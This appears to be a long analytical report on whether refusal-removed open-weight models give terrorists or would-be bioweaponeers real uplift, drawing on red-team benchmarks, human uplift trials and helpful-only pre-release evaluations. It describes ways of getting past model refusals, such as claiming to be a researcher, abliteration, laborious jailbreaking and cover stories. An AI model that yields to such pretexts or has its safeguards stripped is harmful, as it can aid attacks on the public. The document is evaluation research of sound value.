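### One question at a time

Tech Against Terrorism listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 in the press release) and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which had open weights. It graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model, each to a single question in English. The testers used no jailbreaks, asked no follow-up questions and did not try again after a refusal, whereas a real user would. The pilot therefore probably understates how much help the unaltered models would give. It can't understate the altered models' help by much, because they complied with nearly everything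 at the first attempt. A more persistent tester would probably have found a smaller gap between the altered and unaltered models.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. Of all responses, 32% gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW. So about a quarter of the 43% that were not full refusals gave nothing usable beyond such a search.

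Two of the 27 models were refusal-removed versions published by third parties, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The team also tested the standard versions of these models, but the press release gives no search-adjusted scores for either the altered or the standard versions. If the altered models' answers beat a search as often as answers did across the whole sample, they would have given usable help on roughly 66% and 74% of requests. The true figures could be lower if altered models answer questions they know little about, or higher if models mostly refuse the questions that a search answers badly.

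Removing refusal adds help only where the parent model refuses, and refusal rates varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning with AI agents. For a typical parent model, removal could therefore affect most explosives requests but only about a third of requests on the other subjects.

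### What a false reason already gets

Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. The user stated an intention to cause harm, gave no particular reason, or claimed to be a researcher. Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated harmful intent to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Those averages presumably include the two altered models, which comply whatever reason the user gives. The table removes their effect, assuming that every model received the same number of prompts and that the altered models complied with 94.5% of the prompts in each version, the average of their two scores.

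| Stated purpose | All 27 models | 25 unaltered models (estimate) | Further gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 17% | 11% | 84 points |
| Research | 42% | 38% | 57 points |

On this estimate, one false sentence closes about a third of the gap between the parent model's compliance rate and the altered model's. Removing refusal still adds a good deal, but comparing the altered model with a parent whose user has admitted terrorist intent exaggerates the effect, because few attackers would need to admit it.

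The published figures also don't make clear what counts as "compliance". If it included every response short of a full refusal, the three versions should average 43%. That would require models to comply with about 70% of the requests that gave no reason, far more than when the user claimed to be a researcher. The 17% and 42% figures therefore probably exclude some partial answers. The altered models' 89% and 100% may use the same definition or a looser one. If the definition is looser, the gains in the table are too large.

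The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that in the second edition, users who said they were terrorists got usable answers in just under 2% of cases, while those who said they were safety researchers got them in 16.9%. These averages probably exclude the altered models. The second edition tested 13 of them, and if they had answered everything, they alone would have raised an average over its 134 ranked models to almost 10%. The models and questions had changed since the pilot, so the lower rates do not show that developers had improved their safeguards.

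### How the pilot measured a web search

An automated agent built the baseline by running web searches equivalent to the prompt and gathering what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added to this baseline. For weapons questions, they also had to consider accuracy, since a confident wrong answer gives no uplift.

On questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

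Most of the models in these counts must have had their refusal intact. Even if each count includes both altered models and all four closed models, at least nine unaltered open-weight models beat the search at least once, and at least three gave accurate operational content. A person could therefore get some of this help by asking a free, unaltered model a plain question. The counts don't show how much more the altered models helped, because a model that beat the search once counts the same as one that beat it every time.

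Counting models by their single best answer also magnifies grading errors. Suppose that each model received 30 weapons questions and that graders wrongly judged 2% of the responses to be better than the search results (both figures are invented). About 12 of the 27 models would then appear to beat the search at least once, even if none did. The finding about accurate operational content is more persuasive because it required more than a marginal advantage over the search results, but it too depends on who checked the accuracy, which is not in the press release.

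The baseline could also be too weak. An agent that searches clumsily or stops early makes every model look more useful, and if the agent ran on a model with refusal training, it may have declined some searches. The time limit also makes speed count as uplift. Hadley told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, and that models change how quickly, easily and completely they find it. Someone willing to spend a weekend searching would gain less than the benchmark suggests. Trials that give a control group only the internet don't rely on an automated searcher.

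### Parents and altered copies in the second edition

The October edition tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. It used 627 prompts, with about 209 requests each written in three versions. According to *IA y terrorismo*, from the technology site ENTER.CO, the versions this time were an open statement of terrorist intent, a covert operation and a claim to be a safety researcher.

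A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more severe subjects. Two models, both from Anthropic, passed, and 81 failed. All 13 altered models failed, but the rule does not distinguish a model that answers everything from one that gives one disqualifying answer in hundreds of prompts. Twenty-four models gave a complete answer to a user who openly claimed to be a terrorist, and at least 11 of them were not among the 13 altered models.

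The scores separate the original models from their altered copies much better. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and an abliterated version about 3. The altered version refused none of the requests, according to Yeni Safak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*. Dombrowski and colleagues had found a similar change in the same model, whose compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from zero to 98%. Falcon3-7B scored 99 and refused a question about terrorist fundraising, but its altered copy answered with 12 tactics.

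These results show a near-total change in willingness to comply, but they do not measure uplift. The second edition tests only whether a model supplies the requested content. According to the report's own description, quoted by CBS News, it does not test whether anyone could use that content. A list of 12 tactics from a small model released in 2024 may contain nothing beyond what a web search would return. In a related objection, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", since refusals can also block useful work.

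Software probably graded most of the answers in the second edition. Hadley says his group can run the benchmark for $500. Even if that covers only one model, it comes to about 80 cents per answer, which is too little to pay experts. Software can recognise a refusal fairly reliably, but it is less reliable at judging whether an unfamiliar technical procedure would work.

### Misuse on record

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks public cases in which AI assisted a plot or an attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases include violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, and the deaths might have happened without AI. One case is the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*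 (2026), the plotters' engineer had used both ChatGPT and YouTube for research, but this doesn't establish whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

The best-described cases involve ordinary hosted products. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. Those from Boko Haram described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and fix weapons. Dexter Ingram points out in *The Handler Was the App* that this is testimony without server logs, and that it doesn't prove the fighters became more lethal. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats (not the company behind Kimi), observed extremists exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Evidently, some extremists still pay for a hosted chatbot and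 try to get around its refusals rather than turn to a free altered model.

None of these accounts identifies a refusal-removed model in a documented plot. CBS News reports that the second edition found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. A self-identified Nazi had taken a model with its refusal removed, given it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that alludes to neo-Nazi number codes. This shows that an extremist saw a market for such a model, but no attack has been tied to it. Puresource News also reports, second-hand, that the Counter Extremism Project found a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who made an unverified claim to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

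Altered models are easy to find, so a shortage of them does not explain the thin record. ENTER.CO reports that the average time for an altered copy of a new model to appear online fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three. In September 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 29,000 repositories that advertised uncensored models.

But private use is also less likely to appear in the record. Investigators can request chat logs from a company, while a model on someone's own computer leaves evidence only on that computer. Court cases also appear months or years after the conduct they describe. Suppose a tenth of all AI-assisted plots used altered models. If investigators detected those plots as easily as plots that used hosted models, the chance of finding none among 30 recorded cases would be about 4%. If they detected them only a quarter as often, the chance would be about 44%. So even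 if the tracker contained no such cases, some plots could still have used altered models.

### Does private access matter in itself?

Hadley argues that a refusal-removed model helps a terrorist even when the same information is available elsewhere. It runs on private hardware without an account, so no company can log the conversation, filter the answers or withdraw the model. It also holds a conversation, which he compares to having a bomb-making coach instead of a manual. He thinks small pieces of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange, even if no single answer is decisive.

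Most of that privacy comes from the open weights. Someone who runs the parent model at home has the same privacy and can reword a refused question repeatedly without risking a ban. Removing refusal adds the answers that the parent would still refuse after rewording, and it saves the user from having to reword the others.

Removing refusal also changes how the model responds to the person. When testers posing as terrorists asked how to radicalise someone, the original Llama suggested talking to a mental health professional, while the altered copy offered 14 points and expressed no concern. A comparison with search results does not capture the loss of that discouragement, and single questions cannot show whether the discouragement would influence anyone over weeks of conversation.

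Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that generative AI makes some terrorist work more efficient without transforming what terrorists can do. They analyse its affordances, meaning what it enables a particular user to do. They take two existing lists of traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as being cheap, simple, reliable and hard to detect, and group the traits into capability, availability and effect. Generative AI does well on availability, but they find little evidence that prompting it produces a workable new method of attack.

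Their historical examples favor simple tools. The Provisional IRA used a cheap parking-meter reminder as a bomb timer, whereas al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons and has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. They also describe "false affordances", where a tool appears able to do something it cannot. A refusal-removed model that confidently gives a wrong procedure would be an example.

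Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but thinks it makes altered open models more worrying, because they are cheap, easy to use and adaptable. His argument is plausible for small models but weaker for the most capable ones, since a model the size of Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a home computer. Hadley answers that someone could host an altered model as a service in a permissive country. The operator could then log customers' conversations or cut off their access, so customers would lose much of the privacy they would have running a model themselves. The lists are also weak evidence for either side because, as Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether they predict what terrorists adopt.

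Other analysts are closer to the sceptics about how much AI will change terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Glazzard and colleagues add that spending money and attention on hypothetical AI attacks leaves less for other counterterrorism work. This is a fair objection to an expensive programme, but it has little force against a benchmark that costs $500.

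The value of private access depends largely on why terrorists have not made more use of AI. Glazzard and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that the tools solve few of terrorists' operational problems and that using them risks surveillance. A private model removes only the second obstacle. Juelich's interviews, if accurate, count against both explanations for Boko Haram, whose members found practical uses for chatbots and used hosted ones despite the risk of surveillance. Foreign instructors had trained them on laptops with software to hide their connections. As long as such groups can get what they want from hosted models, they have little reason to switch to a weaker private one. They would have more reason if the companies hosting the models became better at refusing them or reporting them to the police.

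## Trials with people who had a model and people who did not

A trial with people uses a control group in place of Tech Against Terrorism's automated searcher. One group gets a model and the internet, the control group gets only the internet, and graders compare what the two groups achieve. The results reflect problems that a test of answers misses, such as participants asking the wrong question, believing a wrong answer or ruining a sample.

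Such a trial measures what a model adds, which is not the same as what removing its refusal adds. If S is a group's average result, then

S(altered) − S(internet) = [S(parent) − S(internet)] + [S(altered) − S(parent)]

The left side is the altered model's total uplift over the internet, and the last bracket is the part that comes from removing refusal. To measure that part, a trial needs one group with the parent model and another with the altered version. No published trial appears to have included both groups, although an exercise in 2023 came close.

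### Early trials with Llama 2 and GPT-4

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each typed requests into two models side by side: Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model, and a version that outside developers had trained to be uncensored. The researchers had trained the uncensored version further on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

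The participants posed as bioterrorists who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The team chose this virus because most people now have some immunity from its modern descendants. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web for papers that the models suggested. They were supposed to make their harmful purpose obvious, and 11 of the 17 followed that instruction closely. The parent model almost always refused them, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer.

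The team graded the chats against a private list of the information a person would need along several routes to the virus. Nobody collected enough to complete any route, though one person came very close. All but one participant said the altered model was much more helpful than the original.

The main objection is that the exercise had no internet-only group. Gopal and colleagues write that websites and scientific papers contain enough information to map out several routes, so a participant with a search engine might have got just as far. The exercise also can't give each model a separate score, because every participant used both. One participant got answers from the parent model by using the altered version's advice on a cover story.

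As in the terrorism benchmark, openly malicious requests widened the gap between the two models. The team asked for such requests to imitate future models that would refuse every dangerous request, however well the user disguised it. The team said, however, that the original Llama 2 could provide the same information after laborious jailbreaking, so removing refusal mainly saved work for a patient user.

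Participants also lost considerable time to the altered model's invented references and false facts. The team found that the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which most novices can't do.

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. These differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for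 them.

OpenAI did not compare the ordinary GPT-4 with the research version, which had weaker safeguards. But if the research version raised scores by less than a point over the internet alone, removing refusals can hardly have added more than that, unless people with the ordinary version would have done worse than people with only the internet.

### Planning a weapon with Claude

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a much larger effect. In the trials it describes, people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group,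 and their plans contained far fewer critical failures.

The groups had only 8 to 10 people each. With nine people per group, the average scores have to differ by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary within a group) to be significantly different on a conventional test. The gap Anthropic describes may well be large enough, but its size remains uncertain because one or two unusually capable people can shift the average of a group of nine considerably.

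Anthropic contrasts its finding with a 2023 experiment of similar design, in which the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, but the safeguards also differed. RAND's participants used public versions and complained about refusals, whereas Anthropic's had an unrestricted model, so refusal could explain part of the difference in results. OpenAI's study is evidence that the models' ability mattered more, since GPT-4 helped little even with weakened safeguards.

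Anthropic reported in March 2025 that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail in the real world. When graders award points for each correct step, one plan can score much higher than another even though both would fail.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) might be less of an obstacle than many biologists believed. It then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

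### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Those two organisations helped to fund the largest laboratory trial so far. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

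The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or a list of the right materials. They had five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks imitate reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

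The group with models could use everything that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5. The control group could use search engines, YouTube and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post questions. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

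The companies' safety filters were off. Hong and colleagues do not say that anyone removed the models' own refusal training. Refusals were probably rare anyway, because participants asked for help with ordinary, harmless laboratory work.

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The table shows success rates for every task. The ratio is the rate with models divided by the rate without them, and the interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. Several of the percentages are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

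| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

No difference is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes close. People with models also finished that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, however, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference is significant. This result is only moderately strong evidence because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

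The models were better at helping with cell culture than with molecular cloning. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For molecular cloning, they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments, and the models often got this wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but did not request the correct materials any sooner.

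Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills people can learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which also allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that having a language model makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. On a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 would raise the success rate to 28%.

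The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the test registered in advance. Multiplying 1.42 by itself three times also doesn't give the gain on the core sequence, because people who are good at one task are often good at the next. The statistical model's estimate for the sequence is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

The success rates don't capture signs of partial progress. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models reached each step, except for the final step of molecular cloning. The models evidently helped novices start tasks and get further in them, but the 22 steps are not independent results, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step.

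### How many people a firm answer would take

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core sequence, and the experts and skilled forecasters surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference they planned for. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed an important effect.

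Suppose the true effect of the models were to double success from 6.6% to 13.2%. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The terms in square brackets come to 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762. The squared difference is 0.066² = 0.00436. So

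n = 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.00436 ≈ 317

or about 320 people per group with a little rounding up. That is more than four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and needs fewer people, but even that would take about 250 per group. By their own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real doubling would therefore probably have gone undetected.

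Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. If models raised success on the core sequence by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.4%, detecting the increase would take about 1,500 people per group, each of whom would need laboratory space for eight weeks. Even detecting the difference in the cell culture result, 55% against 69%, would take about 200 people per group for 80% power.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence that there is no effect. If mid-2025 models had enabled most novices to complete the sequence, the team would have seen it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors, people are becoming more skilled at using them, and specialised tools could help further. On the other hand, someone working alone would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory,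 which the participants didn't have to do.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

A second 2026 study used many of the same models but found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. The problems included multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions and long coding or design tasks, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours.

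Ten people without science backgrounds, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film, did the multiple-choice and written problems. They alternated between working with models and without them, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the long tasks, each either with models or without them. Participants with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those without models could search the web but had to avoid AI search summaries.

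Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The effect is large and well above what chance would explain.

The table gives scores as percentages for some of the tests. Experts answered the troubleshooting and pathogen questions with the internet but without models.

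| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5 | 28 | 22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 | 41 | 31 |
| Coding task with DNA fragments | 17 | 78 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58 | 53 | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the two tests shown. This difference weakens the claim that models raised novices above expert level. It doesn't affect the comparison between novices with and without models, because the time limits were the same for both.

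The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not getting the best out of the models. The gap also indicates that a novice could improve just by accepting the answer from the right model, which is possible in a written test but not at a laboratory bench.

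Ten people supplied the answers for most of the tests, and usually only two attempted each question, so the result may partly reflect who those ten were. They also knew when they had a model, so some may have tried harder when they did. But it would take a lot of extra effort to turn 5% into 17%, especially as the controls also had hours to work.

### Were refusals an obstacle?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. If that were right, removing refusal would add very little for such users, because refusals were not stopping them.

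The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. The notes responded to general prompts, such as a request to describe when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, and not to a question about safeguards. A language model then searched the notes for complaints about refusals, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it counted as having no difficulty.

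The automatic labelling was also unreliable. It found mentions of model refusals in the notes of 25% of participants with models and 22% of controls, who had no model to refuse them. The percentages for participants with and without difficulty don't fit a total of 57. They match 69 out of 77 for those without difficulty and 8 out of 77 for the rest, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each test.

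The type of task also matters. Most of the problems resembled exam questions, which models rarely refuse, as the WMDP results showed. Long-Form Virology, however, is a design task with several stages, and when the researchers gave it to four models directly, two refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only one of the eight tests on which people with models did no better than the controls.

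Refusals may have contributed to that result, but the researchers think the likely reason is that they gave all participants the key scientific paper, so the controls already had the information that a model would otherwise have found for them. They also left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants, which may also have affected the result. The study therefore can't show whether models without refusal would have helped people more, even on the test where refusal was most common.

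Participants could also ask another model if one refused, so removing refusal from a single model would have added less for them than for someone with only one chatbot.

### Why plans, computer tasks and bench work give different answers

The laboratory and computer trials used largely the same generation of models, so model ability can't explain most of the difference between a ratio of 3.4 and one of about 1.4, and the nature of the work explains much more of it.

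On a written task, the model can produce the answer that graders mark. About 80% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study asked a model directly for an answer at least once. In a laboratory, participants have to put the answer into practice by hand, recognise healthy cells and keep samples free of contamination. A model can describe these skills, but participants still have to learn them.

Researchers also score the tasks differently. The graders of Anthropic's weapon plans gave credit for individual steps, so a model that filled three gaps in a plan would raise its score even if a fourth gap made the plan unworkable. Zhang and colleagues marked most answers as entirely right or wrong, but a wrong answer to one question did not affect the others. In the laboratory trial, a participant who failed any one of three tasks did not complete the core sequence. The laboratory results look more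 like the written ones when measured by how far people got, because the group with models was ahead at nearly every step.

The control groups also started from different levels. Some of the computer tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, have answers that are hard to find by searching the web, so the controls scored low and people with a model could score several times as high. In the laboratory, 55% of the controls learned to grow cells from videos and web pages, so a model could not have tripled the success rate.

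Errors also set people back further in the laboratory than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses only one question. A wrong choice of DNA fragment can waste days of work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who had a model and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average.

The laboratory result does not cancel the planning result. Hong and colleagues told participants what to make and provided the equipment and materials, so their trial leaves out the choosing and acquiring that Anthropic tested. A person working alone would need both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raised the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 60% and the chance of carrying one out from 5% to 7%. The chance of doing both would rise from 1% to 4.2%. A model that has a modest effect on laboratory work can therefore have a large effect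 on the whole project's chance of success, although the project would still usually fail.

### What the trials imply about removing refusal

The trials gave participants models with very different safeguards, but nearly all of them used the internet as the only comparison.

| Trial | Safeguards on the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | One refusing model and one altered model | The same people used both |
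| OpenAI, January 2024 | Research version with weaker safeguards | Internet only |
| Anthropic | Safeguards removed | Internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | Filters off, refusal training apparently intact | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Refusals intact | Internet only |

A trial of an unrestricted model still sets an upper limit on what removing refusal can add, which is the model's total uplift over the internet alone. This holds as long as the parent model leaves people no worse off than the internet alone. For Anthropic's planning task the limit is high, because the total uplift was large. We can't tell from the trial how much of that uplift people could have got from the ordinary Claude by rewording their requests.

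For laboratory work, the limit is probably much lower. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial presumably refused almost nothing, since the work was harmless. The result therefore roughly indicates how much a fully compliant model of that generation would help at the bench, which is probably less than a 2.6-fold gain on a typical task. Removing refusal from a model with the same abilities should not add more than that, if dangerous work resembles the harmless version. Dangerous work may differ, though, because its procedures can be harder and less well documented. A model might be more useful for such work because good web pages are scarce, or less useful because it learned from the same scarce material.

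Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that refusal matters less when a task doesn't look dangerous. Their participants gained a lot from models that could still refuse, so the first bracket in the equation was already large. In Gopal and colleagues' study, by contrast, people stated a harmful purpose and the parent model gave them almost nothing. How much removing refusal adds for a real attacker depends on which case is closer to what the attacker does. The terrorism benchmark suggests that falsely claiming to be a researcher already gets round some refusals.

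These findings also come from older models. Apart from the two early studies, the trials used closed models from 2025, whose weights the public can't alter. Open-weight models have since overtaken o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so anyone with the hardware can now run an altered model of roughly that standard. Nobody has tested one in a trial of this kind, and the participant studies in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards used closed models.

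A direct test would randomly assign people to the internet alone, the internet with a parent model, or the internet with its refusal-removed version. Participants would have to be free to reword refused requests, as real users are. Laboratory work would be a poor choice because it would need too many participants. If 8% of people succeeded with the parent and 9.4% with the altered version (both invented rates), the formula gives more than 6,000 people per group. Computer tasks would be much more practical because each participant can answer many questions. Distinguishing 11% accuracy with the parent from 17% with the altered version would take about 520 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher, but still within reach of a study like Zhang and colleagues'. The questions would have to be ones the parent refuses,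 which means giving novices an unrestricted model and hazardous problems under close supervision.

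## Versions without refusal in the risk evaluations of closed models

Developers of closed models use helpful-only versions, which comply with nearly every request, to estimate risk before a release. They need these versions because most tests count a refusal as a failure, so a model that could do dangerous work but refuses gets the same score as one that is unable to do it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the planned launch version with a helpful-only copy. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the main difference between the two was learned refusal. One task was to design genetic sequences that would pass the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch version refused outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any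 model SecureBio had tested.

Someone who saw only the launch version's result could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the skill. But the jump from nothing to a record score also exaggerates what refusal blocked, because the helpful-only version usually found a method that was already known and that SecureBio considers inconvenient to carry out.

Refusal mattered much less on SecureBio's knowledge tests, where the launch version beat every earlier model on three of the four tests and every human expert on all four. In a protein-design test, the launch version led on all the tasks it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. Earlier tests showed a similar contrast. Models rarely refuse WMDP's exam questions, but two of four models refused most or all of Long-Form Virology. Testers therefore need a helpful-only version mainly for tasks that require a plan or a design.

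### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test a model with and without its safeguards and report both results. A test without safeguards approximates the harm someone could do with unrestricted access, but it may underestimate that harm because testers can't be sure they have elicited everything the model can do. A test with safeguards estimates what a user can get from the product. It gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, since someone may later find a better jailbreak.

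Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases.

| Dangerous capability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Hosting the model or releasing its weights is probably safe |
| None found | Weak | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| Found | Strong | Host the model with restrictions and keep the weights private |
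| Found | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any deployment |

Their advice on publishing weights depends almost entirely on the first column. Strong refusal can make a dangerous model acceptable to host, but not to release for download, because users could remove the refusal. Testing refusal is still useful when a model has no dangerous capability, because it shows whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a stronger model.

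Results with safeguards in place can also show how much removing refusal could add. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that it correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. If GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the other 34%, removing refusal could at most triple the number of useful answers, assuming equal accuracy. On the DNA-screening task, the launch version didn't comply with any requests, so the helpful-only version's entire score was a gain.

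Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version "before" safeguards may never have existed. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only version for the tests, and it may differ from the product in more than its refusals.

### Which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) covers two products with the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers that detect high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these classifiers and is available only to vetted partners. As its helpful-only version, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of the model without harmlessness training, rather than either product.

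Anthropic's risk policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

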